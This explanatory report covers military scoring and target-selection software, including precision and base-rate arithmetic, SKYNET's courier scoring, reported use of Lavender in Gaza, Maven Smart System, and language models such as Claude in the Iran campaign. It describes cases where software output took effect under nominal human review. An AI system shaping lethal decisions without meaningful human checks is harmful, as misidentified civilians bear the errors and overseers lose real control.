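# Automated Scoring and Target Selection in Military Systems Without Human Review

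## What is scored, what is selected and where a person can check it

Armed forces use software for scoring and selection in both targeting and purchasing. In targeting, the software scores people, buildings and vehicles, and those selected may be attacked. In purchasing, it scores bids, research proposals and requirements (official statements of a capability the force wants), and selection determines which are kept or funded. In both fields, a person is usually supposed to check the software's output before it takes effect.

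The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017. Its machine-learning software marks objects of interest, such as vehicles, in drone video faster than analysts can find them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the algorithm brings up possible targets and people decide what to do with them.

In purchasing, the US Army had dropped 52 old requirements by October 2024, including one for a Desert Mobility Vehicle System, according to Defense News' *Officials move to purge stale weapon requirements from Army books* (2024). Software searches the files, some of them PDFs from the 1990s, and flags documents that may need review. A person then makes the final assessment.

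The stakes are very different, since the Army can reinstate a requirement and nobody can undo a strike. The arrangement is much the same.

### From detection to attack

The most detailed public description of how American forces choose targets is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), but it is out of date. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an April revision that the Pentagon has not released. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions in the Air Force's targeting doctrine, which follows the joint text. Some of the 2018 terms have probably changed, but the order of the steps is less likely to have changed because it follows from the task itself.

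Suppose a drone video shows a truck. Once the truck is detected, staff can pursue it at once, pass it to the slower planning process for known targets, keep watching, or drop it. They can also enter it on the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools, embassies and anything else that the law or the rules of engagement protect. Identification means working out what the truck is and locating it precisely enough to hit it. Project Maven began with identification. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, lists spotting, identifying, classifying and tracking among the tasks that AI tools now perform or assist on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project.

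Nomination puts the truck forward as a possible target but does not approve it. An analyst opens an electronic folder on the truck and adds intelligence until the folder meets the command's quality standard, and the truck then joins a list of candidates. The commander can then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it if there is a high risk that it is not what it seems or that civilians also use it. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the workload, and an unfavourable reply does not stop the commander from attacking. Vetting only some targets makes sense as long as somebody has correctly guessed which ones are doubtful, but identifying doubtful targets is much of the purpose of vetting.

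A board or similar body must validate each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and can reject it. Trained staff also estimate the harm to civilians from each weapon that might work, and RUSI's list also includes AI-enabled tools for this estimate. Under the 2018 doctrine, nobody may decide to strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set level, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

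At the approval stage, the commander accepts, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. Engagement, the use of force against a selected target, follows, and the people running the attack keep checking the target's identity throughout. The last step is damage assessment, which is also on RUSI's list of jobs. A confirmed miss can lead to a second attack.

On paper, the truck has to pass an initial evaluation, a quality check on its folder, and review by the validation board, the commander and the people running the attack. Any of them can call a halt. But the doctrine also allows a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons to complete every step with a much shorter approval. Targets that turn up at short notice may have less supporting information than targets that staff planned for, so the targets with the least information can also get the fewest checks.

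### From requirement to contract

Purchasing has fewer steps and far more time. Staff write and refine a requirement, and acquisition specialists then base a programme on it. In the Army, a panel called the Army Requirements Oversight Council approves new requirements. The review that dropped the desert vehicle reversed that process, with officials approving removals instead of additions, as Army Times' *US Army rapidly ridding itself of old weapons requirements* (2025) explains. Software helps write requirements as well as remove them. One Army team used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan future business systems. U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War* credits the team with cutting planning and requirements timelines by more than 80%.

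The next stage is the budget. The software behind the Army's review shows how much money goes into a system, how many people work on it and what is planned for it in future budgets. Staff also use it to design five-year funding plans. Companies then bid for the contract. In source selection, evaluators rate the bids against stated criteria and an official picks the winner, which is then awarded the contract. A tool that scores bids is used before the official chooses, much as a targeting tool is used before the commander chooses.

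The council, the budget staff, Congress when it votes the money, and the official who picks the bid can each stop a programme at their stage. People outside the decision can object too. A losing bidder can protest the award, and the office responsible for a requirement can argue for keeping it, but the people in the truck have no chance to object.

### Scores and errors

A score is a number that a system gives an item to show how strongly it fits a category, such as 0.9 for "military truck" or 0.7 for "requirement that nobody funds any more". The system selects items that score above a threshold, which people set. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

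Ranking needs no fixed threshold, because the force takes as many items from the top of the list as it can handle. American target lists work this way. When a draft list holds more targets than the available forces can engage, staff draw a cut line across it based only on estimated resources. If more aircraft and munitions become available, the line moves down, and targets that were below it become likely to be engaged even if nobody has learned anything new about them.

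A score for whether an object is a military truck measures something different from a score for how much its loss would hurt the enemy. Under the 2018 doctrine, analysts judge a target's importance partly by how long its loss would take to affect the enemy and how long the enemy would need to repair it. Neither estimate shows whether they have identified the target correctly. The Army's review of requirements involves the same distinction. Software can find requirements that never received any money, because funding is recorded. But General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, also wanted to know whether a capability was "war-winning", which is not recorded in any database.

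It takes several numbers to describe how often a system goes wrong. Suppose software sorts 1,000 vehicles, 100 military and 900 civilian, as follows.

| | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 810 |

The *base rate* is the share of all the vehicles the software examines that are military (100 of 1,000, or 10%). *Recall* is the share of the military vehicles that the software flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of the civilian vehicles that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of the flagged vehicles that are military (80 of 170, or about 47%).

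People easily mistake a low false positive rate for high precision. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this software leaves 90% of civilian vehicles unflagged, but an officer checking the flagged vehicles would still find that more than half were civilian, because there are nine civilian vehicles for every military one. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, since the software sorts 890 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or 89%, while a program that never flagged anything would get 90% right.

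### In, on and out of the loop

Software that flags trucks, ranks targets or estimates civilian harm is a decision-support system. It provides information, rankings or recommendations, and a person formally decides. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

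The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the directive's categories to the more familiar terms for a human's place in the loop. A human is *in* the loop when the weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. A human is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A human is *out of* the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human involvement.

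A weapon's label depends on how operators are ordered to use it as well as on how it is built. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. That would put a human in the loop, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. The Israeli Harpy drone, by contrast, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s.

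The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a specific group that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time, the directive does not make clear whether the commander or the software selected each one.

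The directive is even less useful for decision-support systems, because its categories describe weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The distinction between systems that advise and weapons may not last long in any case. According to NDTV's report, the April 2026 doctrine contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for targeting generally, not just for a particular drone. The Department replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This may well describe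 current practice, but Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not contain the human-in-the-loop requirement that officials often cite.

### Taking effect without review

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. But a tool that only makes recommendations can still control the outcome if they take effect without human review, meaning that a person first examines them and has the power to reject them.

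Nobody checks a Harpy's choice of target after launch, or the items that a decision-support system does not select. Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. This is a good argument for software that sifts information, but the 830 unflagged vehicles in the table will probably not be checked either. If one of them is a military truck, the force misses a target. If the software is searching for civilians near a target, the estimate of harm leaves out anyone it misses.

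Sometimes human review is only nominal, meaning that a person approves the output without the time, information or authority to reject it on its merits. This failure is the hardest to see from outside because the record shows a human decision either way. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces in Iran had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or roughly one target every three minutes. Reviewers may have had longer than that to check each target, since many teams work in parallel and may have developed some of the targets long before the war. RUSI's article calls the degree of human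 oversight in Iran unclear, and it cannot be determined from the pace alone.

Finally, silence can count as consent. Breaking Defense's *From AROC to CORA* (2025) reports that when the Army's senior leaders mark a requirement for removal, its owners have 30 days to schedule a review, or the requirement is removed. Although a human decision comes first, the owners are the people most likely to know what the requirement is for, and an email they never read has the same effect as their agreement. Joe Welch, a senior Army official, treats the lack of a good reply as a useful sign that the Army can do without the requirement, and often it probably is.

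A weapon with a human on the loop also attacks unless the operator objects, but the operator has much less time to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which expects this kind of supervision to become rubber-stamping, wants Congress to guarantee the operator at least five seconds, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems.

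## Scoring people as suspected fighters

Software can often recognise a military truck by its shape, but a member of an armed group may look like anybody else, so systems that rate people have to infer membership from behaviour, mostly from phone records. The public knows two of these systems in some detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tested SKYNET on Pakistani phone records in about 2012, and the Israeli military has used Lavender in Gaza. Information about SKYNET comes from leaked slides. Much of the information about Lavender comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military contradicts them.

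### From known members to a list

The training examples are people whom an intelligence service already believes to be members. Analysts collect the same facts, known as features, about these people and about everyone else.

A 2021 book on "human-machine teams" describes a method for scoring people as suspected fighters. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, Abraham (2024) identified the book's author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Abraham reports that the commander's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In this method, people choose the first features, and the software finds more over time.

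Training identifies combinations of features that are common among the known members and rare among everyone else. The software then scores the whole population, and everyone above a threshold goes on the list. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, almost every resident had a rating from 1 to 100. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University in 2023, "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

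In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied Lavender, describes its score as a person's statistical likeness to the known cases. A score of 80 can be read as an 80% chance that the person is a member only if somebody has checked that about 80% of the people who score 80 are members.

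### Two lists that are both "90% accurate"

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are members. The base rate is 2%, compared with 10% for the military vehicles in the earlier example. Software with a recall of 90% would select 18,000 of the members. The number of non-members on the list depends on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Members selected | Non-members selected | Length of list | Precision |
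|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 19,960 | 90% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 | 65% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 | 16% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than a third of the people on the list are not members.

A manufacturer could call the software in either row "90% accurate", so an officer who hears only that figure cannot tell which row it describes. In the top row, 90% of the people on the list are members, and 1,960 names are wrong. In the bottom row, the software sorts 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly, but its list contains 98,000 wrong names.

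### Learning from a few confirmed members

Filling in that table requires knowing who the members are, which is what the software is supposed to determine. In practice, an intelligence service has a small group of confirmed members and a very large group of people about whom it knows little. Positive-unlabelled learning is the technique for this situation. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer and found that the tool presented used this technique. It concluded that the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

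Training treats the unlabelled people as civilians, but some of them are hidden members, so it can lower the scores of the people the service wants to find. The confirmed members may also not be typical of the group. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel did not routinely track junior Hamas operatives before the war. If most of the training examples were commanders, the software would have given high scores to people who behave like commanders, and good recall on commanders would be weak evidence that it could find junior fighters.

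Testing is harder still. Suppose the software selects 27,800 people from the territory above, and tests on confirmed members put its recall at 90%. If *p* is the share of the population who are members, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of the population that the software selects is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The service knows that its list contains 27,800 people, or 2.78% of the population, and it estimates that the list includes 90% of all members. It does not know how many members the territory has or what share of non-members are on the list. If the territory has 10,000 members, then 9,000 of the people on the list are members, a precision of 32%. The same list would have a precision of 65% if the territory had 20,000 members and 97% if it had 30,000.

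Analysts can measure precision without knowing how many members there are by drawing a random sample from the list and thoroughly investigating each person in it. The result is only as good as the investigation, and it holds only for the threshold in force at the time. For example, if the service lowers the threshold so that recall rises from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, the list gains 20,600 names, of which 1,000 belong to members. Precision among the new names is under 5%, and precision for the whole list drops from 65% to 39%.

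### SKYNET and the couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts were looking for message couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had seven known courier phones (strictly, seven pairings of a phone number with a SIM card) and records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They wanted to know whether other phones "behave similarly".

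The NSA used 80 features. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* document (2015) shows the kind of behaviour that interested the agency: trips between particular cities, overnight stays, shared contacts, phones that only receive calls, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and phones that their owners often switch off.

To test the software, the analysts set aside each of the seven phones in turn, trained it on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 phones chosen at random. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. Their first method measured how much each phone differed from the average courier phone. When they set it to find half of the couriers, it also selected 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this false positive rate to 0.18%.

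The analysts then added more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile phones that had "interesting" travel patterns. The false positive rate fell to 0.008%, though the software still missed half of the couriers. This method is somewhat circular, because the analysts chose the examples partly by their travel patterns, and travel was also one of the things the software looked for.

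The assumption about the random phones probably did little harm. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random 100,000 phones would include only about two of theirs. Having just seven confirmed phones was a much bigger weakness, since each one changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The analysts also found that the known courier phones mostly clustered together. If their owners worked together or used the same routes, finding the seventh from the other six was easier than finding a courier from a network the NSA had never seen.

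Across 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% would mean 99,000 wrong selections, and a rate of 0.008% would mean 4,400. If the country had 1,000 couriers, the version with the lower rate would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the phones it selected would belong to couriers.

The analysts ranked the phones and looked at the top of the list, rather than proposing to treat everyone above that threshold as a courier. According to a table in a copy of the slides on the website of the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, the NSA already had 21 of the top 500 phones under surveillance, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it is some evidence that the ranking worked. But the NSA puts people under surveillance for many reasons, so a match with its existing suspicions does not show that someone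 is a courier. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travel a lot.

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. One slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). Zaidan already had a number in a US terrorism database, so the software did not create the suspicion, but a high score could easily have looked like confirmation. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. The software may well have measured his travel and calls correctly and still given him a high score, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda goes to many of the same places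 as a courier.

It is unknown whether SKYNET's scores ever led to a drone strike, and the NSA declined to explain how it used them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. His remark makes it plausible that this kind of phone analysis contributed to strikes, but it does not show that SKYNET did. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the dispute over SKYNET. Patrick Ball, a data scientist, attacked the method in an Ars Technica report. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian, questioning whether anyone had based targeting decisions on it.

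According to Just Security, the program probably did not choose targets alone and was more likely one source of intelligence among several. The slides fit that view, since the analysts called their findings preliminary and the second document describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which matter most. How much weight that person gave to a score is still unknown.

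### Lavender according to the officers who used it

The reported use of Lavender went much further. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war that began in October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After Hamas's attack of 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far too many for officers to review by hand.

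Lavender marks people, while a companion system, the Gospel, marks buildings. Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham, the army then approved its general use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer, identified as B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that the person was a man. At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 people.

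The reported error rate of 10% must be a share of the list, which would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were misidentified. A false positive rate of 10% among Gaza's residents, who numbered about 2.3 million, would have put more than 200,000 people on the list by mistake. The Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, takes the figure to mean that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified as members of Hamas.

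That number is probably too low, if the officers' account is right, because the threshold kept changing. On days without enough targets, B. said, the army attacked people with lower scores, and commanders shouted at staff to bring them more. Lowering the threshold usually adds more doubtful names, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone took a new sample each time. The sample's size is a smaller problem, since even 300 names would give a margin of error of about three percentage points.

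Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The exchange does not mention Lavender, but it makes B.'s description of the demand for targets easier to believe.

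The air force also needed to know where the people on the list were before it could bomb them. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when someone entered their family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The sources said the army chose homes partly because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

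Strikes on homes made mistakes much deadlier because they could kill a whole family, as could strikes on people who had been correctly identified.

Some of the officers defended Lavender. B. said that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument has some merit, since human analysts also make mistakes. A fair judgement of Lavender would compare its error rate with theirs, but the only reported measurement is of the software.

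The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks after that. The figure of 37,000 counts people marked, many of whom may never have been attacked, and B. spoke of killing "thousands".

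### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026). The IDF says that it updates the database regularly and verifies the data, that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that being in it is never enough to make someone a target.

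Under the IDF's procedures, a trained analyst has to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack. The IDF says these rules apply however accurate a tool is. It also argues that its tools reduce mistakes by directing analysts to relevant information they might otherwise miss.

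Part of the disagreement is about what the software does. The IDF's statement mentions no scores or thresholds, while the officer who lectured in Tel Aviv described both. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. If it was another tool, the IDF's description of Lavender could be accurate, and the other tool could have done the scoring. Either way, the evidence that Israel has a system for scoring people comes from its own officers and does not depend on anonymous sources. The lecturer insisted, as the IDF does, that people make the decisions.

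The more important disagreement is about what officers did in the autumn of 2023. The IDF's statement mostly sets out what its rules require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what they did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both accounts may be largely correct. On this view, the army built the tools to help analysts, and in the rush after 7 October officers began to treat the recommendations as approved targets. That would explain why the sources said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. But the IDF has not accepted this explanation, and told Abraham that its staff examine each target individually.

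Others have defended the IDF's account. Elliott cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the software's recommendations as a very preliminary step, and Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject them. In a reply to Elliott, a former military lawyer named Cox objected to relying on unnamed sources, who may be biased or poorly informed. His warning is fair, but six officers who describe their own part in the killing are harder to dismiss than a single anonymous critic.

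Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. In September, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods. The film adds testimony, but it comes from a project by the same journalist. In a June paper, Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. In the netzpolitik.org interview, Rehak credits investigative journalism for what is known about the data behind the system, so the paper does not independently confirm how officers used it. The IDF could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the results of the sample or the number of names its analysts rejected.

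### Who counts as a member

Any audit of the list would need a definition of "member". Hamas has a military wing, but it has also run Gaza's government, which employs police officers, clerks and civil defence workers. The IDF's procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as the military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk who fits neither category is not a lawful target under those procedures.

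The training data may have blurred the line between fighters and civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on these workers' phone records will also give high scores to other people who communicate as they do, many of them ordinary civilians.

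A loose definition also changes what the 90% figure means, because the sample was reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas. Suppose analysts check 300 names and find 270 people affiliated with Hamas, including 60 police officers or civil defence workers. The list is then 90% accurate if the target is anyone affiliated with Hamas, and 70% accurate if the target is fighters. Better software would not close that gap, because it comes from the analysts' choice of definition.

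Some people are hard to classify under any definition of a Hamas operative. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary counts, or someone who used to belong and has left. B. said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

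The software scores a phone's activity and assigns the result to the presumed owner, so it can mistake someone using a fighter's old phone for the fighter. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given the phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else.

War makes scores based on phone use less reliable. Unit 8200's commander listed frequent changes of phone as a reason to raise someone's score, and the NSA also looked for people who kept swapping handsets. But civilians under bombardment lose their phones, lend them to relatives and replace them. Changing phones can therefore raise an innocent person's score, or leave a fighter's score attached to a phone that somebody else now carries.

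Home-tracking also relies on the phone, which adds a second source of error. If 90% of the people on a list are members, and 90% of the tracked phones are still with the people listed, then only 81% of the alerts are about a member, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. Human Rights Watch found that even when the right person has the phone, its location data is not accurate enough to establish that the person is in a specific place at a specific time.

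## Detecting and ranking objects and places for attack

Software that looks for objects, such as missile launchers, can start from pictures instead of phone records because a camera can record an object's shape and location. The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. By 2026, American officers could use it to find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike.

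### From drone video to Iran

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Satellites made the problem worse, and an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to get through this backlog.

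In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says the Department wanted the early software to tell men, women and children apart. But an object sometimes covered only three pixels, so Microsoft settled for "people" and "vehicles". Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter. Palantir took over and built the interface that became the Maven Smart System.

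In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers practising everything from finding targets to firing live rounds at them, while developers revised the software every 90 days. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. In the first exercise, the corps took 743 minutes to get from a satellite image of a tank to a rocket strike. By August 2024 it could do the same in under a minute, an officer told C4ISRNET, a defence news site.

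The war in Ukraine made it possible to improve the software with experience from real combat. After Russia's invasion in 2022, American staff looked for Russian equipment and passed its location to the Ukrainians as "points of interest". This was very close to nominating targets, but the Americans avoided the word "target" because the United States did not want to become a party to the war. In one case that Manson recounts, the Ukrainians hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

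All US combatant commands had Maven by the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Department used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. An image-recognition model, trained on pictures that people labelled by hand, draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the Department, took over producing these models in a 2022 reorganisation.

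The next step is fusion, which combines the detection with other information about the same place. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to its version of Maven. The data can come from radar, intercepted communications, drone video and written documents. The combined data appears on one map, which Manson compares to Google Earth, where white dots show what is at each spot and whether it is friendly or hostile.

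Combining data from different sources can expose a mistake, for example when drone footage shows that a supposed launcher is a crane, but it can also spread one. If an old record lists a building as part of a military base, the map will show it as military, however good the image recognition is. Klare reports that a preliminary American assessment of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, pointed to outdated maps of this kind.

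An analyst confirms or corrects each candidate's label, and staff decide which candidates to put forward and in what order. According to Klare, commanders can have the software list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack a target such as a launcher. It compares how far away they are, how soon they could strike and how much fuel they need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

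Palantir has not published the details of these algorithms, but the work probably divides roughly as follows.

| Step | How the software works | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Learned from labelled images | Confirm or correct labels |
| **Fusion** | Mostly rules for matching formats, times and places | Resolve conflicting information |
| **Ranking targets** | Criteria that staff set, sometimes applied by a language model | Approve, reject or reorder |
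| **Pairing with weapons** | Mostly calculation from distance, time and fuel | Choose a weapon and order the strike |

Much of Maven's speed may come from the steps that involve the least machine learning. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are roughly right, software that did all the gathering would make an analyst about 33 times as fast, even if it recognised no objects. Cameron Stanley, the Department's AI chief, similarly said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Moving them by hand was tedious, but it may have given more people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

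CSIS describes checking labels in Maven as quick and straightforward, and argues that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

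People also see only a small part of what the software finds. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), the admiral who then headed the NGA, put the number of detections at "millions" a day. Many must be repeated sightings of the same objects, and most have nothing to do with an attack. But no staff could look at them all, so the software largely determines which ones an analyst considers.

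### What a language model adds

An image classifier can score a picture only for the categories it was trained on, and testers can check those scores against what the objects turned out to be.

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of what came before. This lets an officer ask it to do things no classifier can, such as rank 40 suspected launchers by how much destroying each one would reduce missile fire over the next two days. The model can use written intelligence reports as well as detections, and it can give a reason for each launcher's rank. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns across thousands of detections.

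The ranking is much harder to test than the classifier's score, because no photograph can show that a launcher should be ranked third. The ranking may also change if the officer rewords the request or lists the launchers in a different order. The model's reasons don't prove that the ranking is right, because the model generates them in the same way as the ranking, and a reason can sound convincing even if it had no effect on the launcher's position. But unlike a bare score, a reason can include evidence that the officer can check. If the model cites a report from Tuesday that places the launcher next to a fuel depot, the officer can read the report.

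A language model can also obscure the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose the classifier gives one object a 60% chance of being a launcher and another a 95% chance of being a radar, and these percentages are accurate. If staff value the loss of a launcher at 10 points and the loss of a radar at 8, the radar should rank first, because its expected value is 7.6 points and the launcher's is 6. A language model that receives only the labels "launcher" and "radar" will probably rank the launcher first and give a convincing explanation of why launchers matter. Even the correct calculation leaves out the harm done if the "launcher" is actually a civilian lorry.

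Language models can also suggest ways to attack a target. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, a user confirms that a tank is present and asks a chatbot for three courses of action. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* reports that the chatbot proposes a fighter jet, long-range artillery, or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. A commander chooses the infantry, and the software plans their route. The scenario was invented, and CSIS notes that the demonstration showed capabilities Palantir was still planning.

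### Claude and Grok in the Iran campaign

Companies and officials have confirmed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of the system. Palantir announced in November 2024 it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that its products were "integrated with Anthropic". Emil Michael, the Department's research chief, said the Department had depended on a single AI vendor. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that forces in Iran were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", but did not name them.

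Claude's role in Iran is known only from reporting, and the reports differ. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together can list targets, rank them, and produce new lists after reviewing the damage from earlier strikes. But in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses said that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. Anthropic's terms required people to make any decision on a military target.

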